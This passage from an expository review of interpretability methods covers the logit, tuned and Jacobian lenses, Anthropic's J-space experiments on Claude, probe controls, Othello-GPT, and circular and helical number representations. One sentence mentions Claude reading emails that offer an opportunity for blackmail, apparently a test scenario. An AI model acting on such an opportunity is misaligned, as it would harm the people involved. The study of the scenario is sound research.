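Whether a model meets Davies's second condition also depends on the pattern in question. GPT-2 XL may well have one mechanism for the Eiffel Tower's location under different wordings. But the tests with Rome and Canada give no sign of a single mechanism for both "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", which a person would call the same fact. If language models have tacit knowledge in this sense, its units are smaller than what people would count as one fact. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open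 whether tacit knowledge justifies attributing knowledge in any stronger sense.

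## Hidden states read as words, and what that leaves out

Causal tracing can show that a hidden state matters for an answer, but not what the state contains. One way to find out is to translate the state into words with the unembedding matrix, as Geva and colleagues did with feed-forward values. A method of this kind, called a lens, returns a ranked list of vocabulary tokens for any layer and position in the text.

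The most detailed results come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that directions linked to words make up a small part of Claude's hidden states but have a large effect on what the model reports and on how it answers multi-step questions.

### Three lenses

The oldest lens is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. For a hidden state h it computes

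logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the normalisation that the model applies just before it. This treats h as if no layers remained. In the last few layers that is nearly true, and the lens works well there. Earlier layers may store the same information in directions that W_U doesn't read, and then the top tokens are often meaningless fragments.

The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to correct for this by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

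tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Training adjusts A and b until the result is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The weakness of this goal is that the lens will output the final answer if it can be predicted from early clues, even when the state still holds only an intermediate step.

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the learned matrix with a measured one. They asked how much each number in the final hidden state changes when someone slightly changes each number in h. The table of these slopes is a Jacobian matrix, and the Jacobian lens averages it over many texts:

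J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The average covers all positions t and all t′ from t onwards. Each layer has one matrix J, and setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The researchers used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, though ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses.

Later positions matter because a model often prepares information before using it. After reading "Michael Jordan", a model is unlikely to output "basketball" next, but it may well output it later in the sentence. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives this example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to the later positions.

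A made-up model with three numbers per hidden state shows how the lenses can disagree. A middle layer stores "France" in the first number, which is 1 if the text is about France and 0 if not. The unembedding matrix reads "France" from the second number and "Paris" from the third. The remaining layers copy the first number into the second, and they set the third to 1 if the first is above 0.5. Leaving out normalisation, the three lenses give these scores for the middle-layer state (1, 0, 0):

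| Lens | "France" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned lens | 1 | 1 |
| Jacobian lens | 1 | 0 |

The logit lens finds nothing because the second and third numbers are still empty. In the training texts, the final scores for both words always equal the first number, so the tuned lens learns to read both from it. The Jacobian lens gives only "France" because a tiny change to the first number changes the score for "France" but doesn't cross the threshold for "Paris". Nanda explains the lens's success in much the same way, saying that a change that small doesn't set off any further computation.

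Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern on a question that leads to "red" by way of the planet Mars. The Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below about 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards. In the first third of the model, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector b, which is the same for every input, so its next-token predictions there depended little on the hidden state.

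The researchers also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts where the model needs a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and large on the other four. But it was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token through most of the network, so the tuned lens is still the better choice for finding out early what a model will say.

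The Jacobian lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether those layers hold little that the model could put into words, or hold such content in a form that an average slope to a distant final layer can't recover.

One experiment suggests that something does change at about that depth, and its main measurement needs no lens. The researchers replaced a country's token embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

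(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". As α rose from 0 to 1, the hidden state in early layers moved smoothly from country B to country A. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The early layers therefore preserve the proportions of the mixed embedding, while the later ones settle on one country.

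### Words that span several tokens

All three lenses return single tokens, but many words span several. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these tokens means north or east, so no row of the embedding table holds the word's meaning, and the model has to assemble it.

Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found a trace of this assembly in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). They trained probes to recover the current token and the tokens just before it from a hidden state. At the last token of a name or a split word, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has replaced the pieces with a representation of the whole, but the drop alone doesn't show what replaced them.

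Guy Kaplan and colleagues tested for the whole word more directly in *From Tokens to Words* (2024). They took the hidden state at the last piece of a word that has no token of its own and fed it to the model in place of a token embedding. The model could often treat this single vector as the complete word, although it had never received such an input in training. By their account, the model combines the pieces into a word mostly in its early and middle layers. It also did this when they split ordinary words artificially, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts".

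A single-token lens can show at most a fragment of a word that spans several tokens. When Claude read emails that offered an opportunity for blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed "black". On a question whose unstated intermediate step was photosynthesis, it showed "phot". Numbers may have the same problem. Nanda points out that many models split numbers into digits but probably still have a direction for twenty-two.

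Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens for whole words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word without using it, and they averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages. The vector for word w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for that word, μ the average over all words, Σ the covariance of the hidden states, and λ a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The subtraction removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot whatever the word is.

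On 126 questions whose middle step was a word of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens got much worse as the word got longer, while this template lens performed about the same. Swapping the template lens's vectors can also change the model's answers. When researchers replaced the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as "German". Doing the same with the fragments "tch" and "beeth" didn't work. However, the template lens requires someone to choose the words in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the final answer instead of the middle step.

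### Defining the word-linked part

The Jacobian lens gives every vocabulary token a direction, the row for that token in the matrix W_U J. To find out how much of a hidden state consists of such directions, one needs a rule for what counts. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of the directions can produce almost any hidden state, including one that has nothing to do with words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, and only in positive amounts:

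h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

The J-space is the set of all vectors with exactly this form. Any other vector splits into a word-linked part, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder.

For example, in two dimensions with word directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and k = 1, the nearest allowed point to (4, 1) is (4, 0), which accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the original point's squared length. For (2, 2), the best single direction accounts for only 50%. With k = 2, both points would score 100%, and the measure would no longer distinguish them.

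To choose k, the researchers kept adding word directions until another one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happened at about 25 directions for a typical state. Those 25 never explained more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states beyond what random directions explain. By this definition, at least 90% of the variance is therefore not linked to words.

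Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude had read only "shark" in a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, before Claude had read most of them. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any point across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, the first colour displaced most of the animals. In their part of the commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache also suspect that the directions often show several facets of one thing.

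A sparse autoencoder gives some idea of what the remainder contains. At most about 15% of its features pointed mainly at a few words without simply predicting the next token. The features least tied to words included one for the loop variable in code that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. A model needs such details to write correct text but rarely has to mention them. Sparse autoencoders may divide hidden states in the wrong places, so the 15% figure is rough.

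### Replacing one word with another

The variance figures describe what is present in the hidden states. To test what the model uses, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one word for another inside the network. For the directions v_s and v_t of two words, they worked out how much of each the hidden state contains and exchanged the two amounts:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with V = [v_s v_t] and c = V⁺h

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the best-fitting amounts c, and σ swaps them. A state with 3 units of "soccer" and none of "rugby" ends up with 3 units of "rugby" and none of "soccer", while the part of the state at right angles to both directions stays the same. When Claude had to think of a sport and then name it, this swap changed its answer from soccer to rugby.

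Any direction that encodes soccer might produce that result, so it alone doesn't show that word-linked directions are special. The researchers therefore also obtained a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before Claude answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The word-linked part of these vectors accounted for a median of only 6–7% of their variance. They then repeated the experiment with the word-linked part and the remainder separately.

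A second experiment used two-hop questions, which have an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. The researchers again built a separate vector for each middle step, this time by averaging hidden states over other prompts that imply it. The word-linked part accounted for 10–15% of the variance here.

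| What they exchanged | Naming a chosen item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-hop questions: new answer is the top output |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Word-linked part of the separate vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word-linked part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The two columns use different standards of success, so only comparisons within a column mean much. In both columns, the small word-linked part produces most of the effect.

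In the third row, later layers could work out the new word from the remainder and write it into the word-linked directions. In the last row, the researchers held those directions at their original values, and most of the remainder's effect disappeared. The remainder evidently contains usable information about the middle step, but the model mostly has to convert that information into word-linked form before it affects the answer.

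The direction for "spider" may already contain some "eight", in which case the exchange would change the answer without changing any reasoning. If so, exchanging the middle step and exchanging the answers should work at the same depth, but exchanging the middle step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda considered a related possibility, that France and Paris share a general direction for Frenchness, and thinks this timing makes it unlikely. But in his own tests on an open model, exchanging the answer was about as effective as exchanging the middle step on some prompts, so the objection may still hold for some questions.

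A single exchange can also change the answers to several kinds of question. When the researchers exchanged "France" for "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the right new answer came first 76 times, and 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. At normal strength, the exchange succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with number words.

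The zero may mean that Claude computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its directions for them don't match those of the number tokens. Numbers do appear in the lens in other cases. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

### Tasks that don't depend on the words

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for tasks that Claude could still do after such an exchange. They gave it a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states at the accompanying question. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were similar for all eight passages.

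The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks, including those where exchanging it made no difference. So a word can appear in the lens without the model using it for the task. The exchange covered only the question, though, so attention could still read from the Spanish passage, which may partly explain why the continuation didn't change.

In the line-wrapping experiment, the researchers made the exchange at every position. To continue text with a fixed line width, a model must track the length of each line. Claude wrapped its continuation at about the right column, but the lens showed no numbers while it did so. When asked how long a line was, Claude answered 46, and the lens showed numbers at 20 positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered F, and the lens showed numbers at even more positions, although Claude never output one.

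The researchers then exchanged every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties. The reported length became 65 and the letter became S, but the line break stayed where it was. That last result follows almost automatically, since there is little to exchange when the lens shows no numbers. What the experiment does show is that Claude has a usable line length in some form other than number words, and that it converts this into number words when a question calls for them. (The form it takes is a curved arrangement of hidden states, which researchers found with other methods.)

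The word-linked directions and the rest of the hidden state can also change independently. In another test, Claude read JavaScript code with instructions to imagine it was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for real Python code, applied only to the rest of the hidden state, barely moved. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations but left "past" far down in the lens. The word-linked part followed the instruction but, unlike the rest of the hidden state, did not reliably reflect the text.

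Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every position over a range of layers. They spared words that the model was about to say, so that the test would concern its reasoning and not its output. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero when they did this over the widest range of layers. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less. On standard tasks, the effect depended on the task:

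| Little or no loss | Below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | TriviaQA |
| Finding the odd one out | Two-hop questions |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | Summarising |
| Judging sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging grammar | Translating, decoding a cipher, writing sonnets |

Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. This supports the view that the word directions hold intermediate results, because a model that writes those results down has less need to store them internally.

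Gurnee and colleagues describe the left column as tasks that need only shallow processing or recall, and the right column as tasks that need inference. TriviaQA is in the right column but fits this description poorly, because its questions ask for facts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says Claude doesn't need the J-space to recall simple facts. The table can be described at least as well by where the answers come from. In every task on the left, the possible answers are in the prompt or come from a short fixed list, while in most tasks on the right, the model has to come up with the words itself. Removing directions linked to words might well make that harder, even if the directions for the most likely next words are left in place.

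General damage to word production can't be the whole explanation. The model did better when it wrote out its steps, even though it then had to produce many words of its own. Replacing one intermediate step with another also produces a specific new answer, which general damage to word production wouldn't do. But the table alone isn't enough to distinguish effects on reasoning from effects on finding words.

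### A small share of variance with a large effect

It is tempting to conclude from the 10% figure that word-linked directions are a minor part of how Claude works. The exchanges show why that doesn't follow. Variance measures how much a hidden state varies along some direction. The effect on the output also depends on how strongly later layers respond to that direction. For a small change δ to the hidden state, the change in an output score is approximately

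g · δ

where g is the slope of the score with respect to the hidden state. Variance contains information about the typical size of δ and none about g.

Suppose a hidden state has two independent numbers, one that is always 1 or −1 and one that is always 4 or −4. Their variances are 1 and 16, so the first number accounts for about 6% of the total variance. That share is the same whether the next layer uses only the first number, which then determines the entire output, or only the second, in which case the first has no effect.

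Claude's weights seem to respond more strongly to word-linked directions. When Gurnee and colleagues passed single directions through the next feed-forward layer, the layer's output was up to about ten times as large for word-linked directions as for random ones. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. This test is only approximate, because a feed-forward layer is nonlinear and normally receives many directions at once.

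The 59% and 5% show how strongly the model responds to equal changes in the two parts, not how much each part naturally contributes, because the researchers scaled all changes to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the scaling enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The ablation is better evidence about the parts' effects at their natural sizes, since it removes only what is already in the hidden state. It also impaired the model's answers to the two-hop questions.

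The share of variance explained depends on the list of words. A more elaborate version of the lens, which uses a trained model to propose phrases of several tokens, explained 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's hidden states. For code that changed a dictionary while looping over it, one of the phrases was "delete keys while iterating". The 31% isn't directly comparable with the 10%, because the researchers first rescaled the hidden states so that directions with little variation counted as much as the others. Still, some of what the single-token lens leaves unexplained may be content that takes a phrase to express.

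The experiments indicate that most of the variation in Claude's hidden states is not linked to individual words, so reading the states only as words misses most of what they contain. Much of this other variation serves tasks such as continuing a text in the right language and breaking lines at the right place. They also indicate that the small word-linked part carries much of Claude's flexible reasoning, in which the model works out something unstated and applies it to whatever the question asks.

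### Outside checks and remaining limits

Anthropic studied its own models, whose weights aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude. But the company released its code and a demonstration that works on open models. It also invited the outside commentaries. Nanda reports that he replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, so the main result is unlikely to be specific to Claude.

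He is convinced that models store intermediate steps in a shared form and that the Jacobian lens gives partial access to it. He is less sure of the more detailed claims about the structure of the J-space, and suspects that some have other explanations or don't hold for other models. He expects the lens to miss some things and to show others that aren't there, so he would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses. He also doesn't consider it the canonical way to find the shared form, since probes and sparse autoencoders may find it too.

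Anthropic's paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of how information becomes conscious in the human brain. In that theory, separate specialist systems all receive the contents of the workspace. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness note in their commentary that the paper doesn't find such separate systems in Claude. The evidence about what the hidden states encode doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain.

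Gurnee and colleagues report that the top words at some positions make no sense to them, and they haven't measured how often this happens. They can't predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter it. They also don't know whether small models have a J-space.

The lens also returns a list of words without the relations between them. It might show "dog", "man" and "bite" for both "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the J-space records such relations in a structure that their lens can't show.

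## Probing for content that has no word of its own

A lens can return only tokens from the vocabulary, so it is poor at finding content such as the position of every disc on a game board. Researchers can use a probe to test for such content because they choose the target in advance. But probes can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the language model, so their scores mean little without controls. The most convincing studies also include an intervention.

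### Training and scoring a probe

For a property with a few possible values, such as the colour of a disc, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(W h + b)

where h is a hidden state, and W and b turn it into one score per value. Training adjusts only W and b, and the score is the probe's accuracy on new texts. For a quantity such as a town's latitude, the probe is a linear regression. Its usual score is R², the share of the variation in the quantity that it predicts.

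A high probe score shows only that the property can be recovered from the hidden states, as the word can be from the ripples in Millière and Buckner's pond. The probe may also be computing much of the property itself. A list of moves fully determines a board position, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from hidden states that record only the moves. A linear probe can compute much less, because it only takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives.

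### What a score has to beat

Using the language model ELMo, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that even linear probes can memorise. Their probes had to choose each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

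| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second learns random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

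A probe can score high on the random-tag control without learning much itself, because hidden states that clearly identify words also make random tags easier to learn. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was learning little by itself.

A control also has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would restore a correct answer when inserted into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis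 still outperformed their controls.

Another common baseline is a network with random weights, which in Ye and colleagues' probing test scored almost as high as the trained one.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, goes a step further and leaves out the network altogether. He trains predictors on simple features of the input and treats their score as a floor. The result for a probe is then

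share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the ceiling is the best possible score given the whole input. He applied this to earlier probes that read the location of named places from Llama-2. The letters in a place's name predict its coordinates with an R² of 0.61 on a world scale, presumably because names in one region resemble each other. The probes still recovered 63–77% of the headroom above that. For places within New York City, the probes did no better than the letters. (Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling for these data and set it to 1, so the percentages are approximate.)

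### A board that the model never sees

The best-known probing study of a state that has no word of its own concerns Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a row of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the move that placed it doesn't determine its current colour.

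Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token names the square where a player puts a disc. There are 60 tokens because the four central squares are already full when the game starts. The model, Othello-GPT, is a toy model with 8 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Its training data contain no ordinary text, pictures of the board or rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move in only 0.01% of cases. When the researchers left out all games with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the model can't have just memorised games.

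The token embedding for a square is the same in every game, so it can't encode the current board. To test whether the hidden states encode it, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than on a network with random weights, where they misclassified at least 26.7%. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% in the best layer, compared with at least 25.4% on the random network. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

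Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for black and white in turn, so it can represent every position relative to the player whose turn it is. When they relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. With the old labels, the best linear probe reached 75%, about what a probe would score by identifying every empty square and guessing the colours of the discs.

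A small calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe that receives m and t can only compute a score of the form

a × m + b × t + c

The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The score therefore can't be positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones, whatever a, b and c are. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply m by t, so the first non-linear probes may have converted "mine" into "black" themselves. A linear probe's failure is also weak evidence, since the researcher may simply have chosen the wrong labels.

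Garg's floor supports the same conclusion about the original linear probes. A predictor that knows who placed each disc but never flips any gets 80% of squares right. The linear black-and-white probe scored 74%, below this floor. When the squares are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead, the floor is 81% and the linear probe closes over nine-tenths of the gap between the floor and 100%, so the hidden states must reflect the flips.

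The linear code appears in more than one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found it even in a model with a single layer. In *MetaOthello* (2026), linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also worked in models that had learned several variants of the game at once, though somewhat less well.

### Making the model play on a different board

Both groups also tested whether the model uses the board. Li and colleagues changed the hidden states in small steps until their probe reported a different state for one square, and then let the model finish its prediction. They counted the mismatches between its top moves and the legal moves on the altered board, and found an average of 0.12 per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the hidden states alone. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the model can't have learned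 the right moves from examples.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding one vector to the residual stream:

x′ = x + α v

where v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square and α sets the strength. Changing a disc's owner this way brought the average number of errors down from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc brought it down from 2.73 to 0.02.

Intervening on Othello-GPT's internal state gives much stronger evidence that it represents the board than the probe scores do. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. After an intervention, Othello-GPT chooses moves that fit a different board from the one in the game, which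 bears on the last two conditions.

The token embeddings do supply some information about the board. A filled square never becomes empty again, so the tokens that have already appeared are enough to determine which squares are full. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy this information from the embeddings of earlier moves. A probe could tell empty squares from full ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% after it, but identifying which player owns each disc takes more layers.

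The board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once most squares are full. But changing the board still changed the model's moves late in the game, so the model seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

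### Days of the week on a circle

A linear probe for a single number assumes that the number grows along a straight line. This is awkward for days of the week, because Sunday should be as close to Monday as Tuesday is. A circle solves the problem. With seven days, the step from one to the next is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees:

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
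| 0° | 51.4° | 102.9° | 154.3° | 205.7° | 257.1° | 308.6° |

Adding four days means turning by four steps of 51.4 degrees, or about 205.7 degrees. Friday is already at 205.7 degrees, so the total is 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of Tuesday. On a straight line from 0 to 6, Friday plus four would give 8, and the model would need a separate step to subtract 7.

Inside a network the angle takes the form of two numbers, its cosine and sine. Friday is (−0.90, −0.43), and so is the turn by four days, because it happens to have the same angle. The rule for adding angles gives

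cos(205.7° + 205.7°) = (−0.90)² − (−0.43)² = 0.62

sin(205.7° + 205.7°) = 2 × (−0.90) × (−0.43) = 0.78

and (0.62, 0.78) is Tuesday. To read off the answer, a model can take the dot product with each day's position. Tuesday gets 1, its neighbours Monday and Wednesday get 0.62, and the other days get less.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found such circles in general language models by grouping similar sparse autoencoder features and examining the shape each group formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay on a circle in calendar order.

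They then tested the circles on questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a probe to map the hidden state at the day's name to the point (cos θ, sin θ) for that day. They then replaced this point with another day's and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all the questions, so that nothing else in it could reveal the original day. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole hidden state with that day's. So two numbers carry nearly all the information these models use about which day the question names.

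GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. Researchers can therefore recover the circles from a model that can't use them for the task they seem suited to.

The intervention doesn't show that the larger models add days by rotation. They could get the starting day from the circle and then calculate the answer another way. A 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues suggests this, since according to its title Llama "uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts".

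*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports evidence that Llama-3.1-8B does not use the space between days on the circle to represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" moves the hidden state slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as though the circle represented time continuously through the week. In Llama-3.1-8B, the times of day moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as much. Pushing the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

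When Gupta and colleagues moved the state around the circle at layer 2, the later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not carry over to quantities that vary continuously, such as colour. But it is a reason not to treat every point on a smooth curve as meaningful when the data cover only seven.

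### Numbers as a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They modelled the hidden state for a number a as

h = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that places these nine numbers in the model's much larger space. With one period the formula describes a helix, which circles around while moving along a straight line. The fit runs in the opposite direction from a probe, since it predicts the hidden state from the number.

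To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle. For 27 + 35, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Sum, without full turns | Angle of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | 72° |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | 223.2° |

The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on it. The circle with period 100 gives the number's rough size, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. The numbers 62 and 162 have the same angle on all four circles, so they differ only along the straight part of the helix.

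Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix fit by intervening on GPT-J's hidden states. They ran a sum with a different first number, replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. In the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real hidden state. When they used the nine directions along which hidden states vary most instead of the helix, it rose by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any data.

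The fit was also much worse on the token embeddings than on the first layer's output. The number embeddings therefore seem to lack the full structure, and the first layer has to complete it.

According to their account of GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the end of the prompt, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. At the last token, a helix for the sum alone fits some layers' hidden states better than 27 general-purpose directions do. Other researchers argue that models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb in individual neurons. Such rules could also produce a helix, so a good fit doesn't exclude this explanation.

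Besides the helix, GPT-J's hidden states must contain something else that helps with multiplication. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the right answer's score by 5.16 out of a possible 7.86, while the nine general-purpose directions raised it by 6.65.

### The position in a line as a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line when it wraps text. They averaged the hidden states for each character count and found that the averages lie along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. This curve is a manifold, a smooth shape inside a larger space.

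A winding curve can keep neighbouring counts further apart than a straight line can. If 150 counts are spaced along a straight line, neighbours differ by less than 1% of the full range, and a small error is enough to confuse them. A curve that bends through several dimensions is longer, so it has room for wider gaps without making the vectors larger.

A token's embedding can encode the length of that token, but the length of the line so far depends on all the tokens since the last break. Attention heads in the early layers add up the token lengths. Other heads compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and the model predicts a line break if the next word won't fit. When the researchers changed the count by intervening on the small set of dimensions that contains the curve, the predicted line breaks changed too. This counting mechanism explains how Claude could keep wrapping lines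 correctly while the Jacobian lens showed no numbers.

### A vector for "give the antonym"

Hidden states can also encode what to do with a word. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a language model will usually continue with "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd and colleagues searched GPT-J and several larger language models for the state that encodes this instruction.

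They began with interventions and needed no probe:

1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token.
2. They scrambled the example pairs, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and put the recorded outputs back one head at a time. A small number of heads did most to restore the right answer.
3. They added up the average outputs of those heads. The sum is the function vector for the task.

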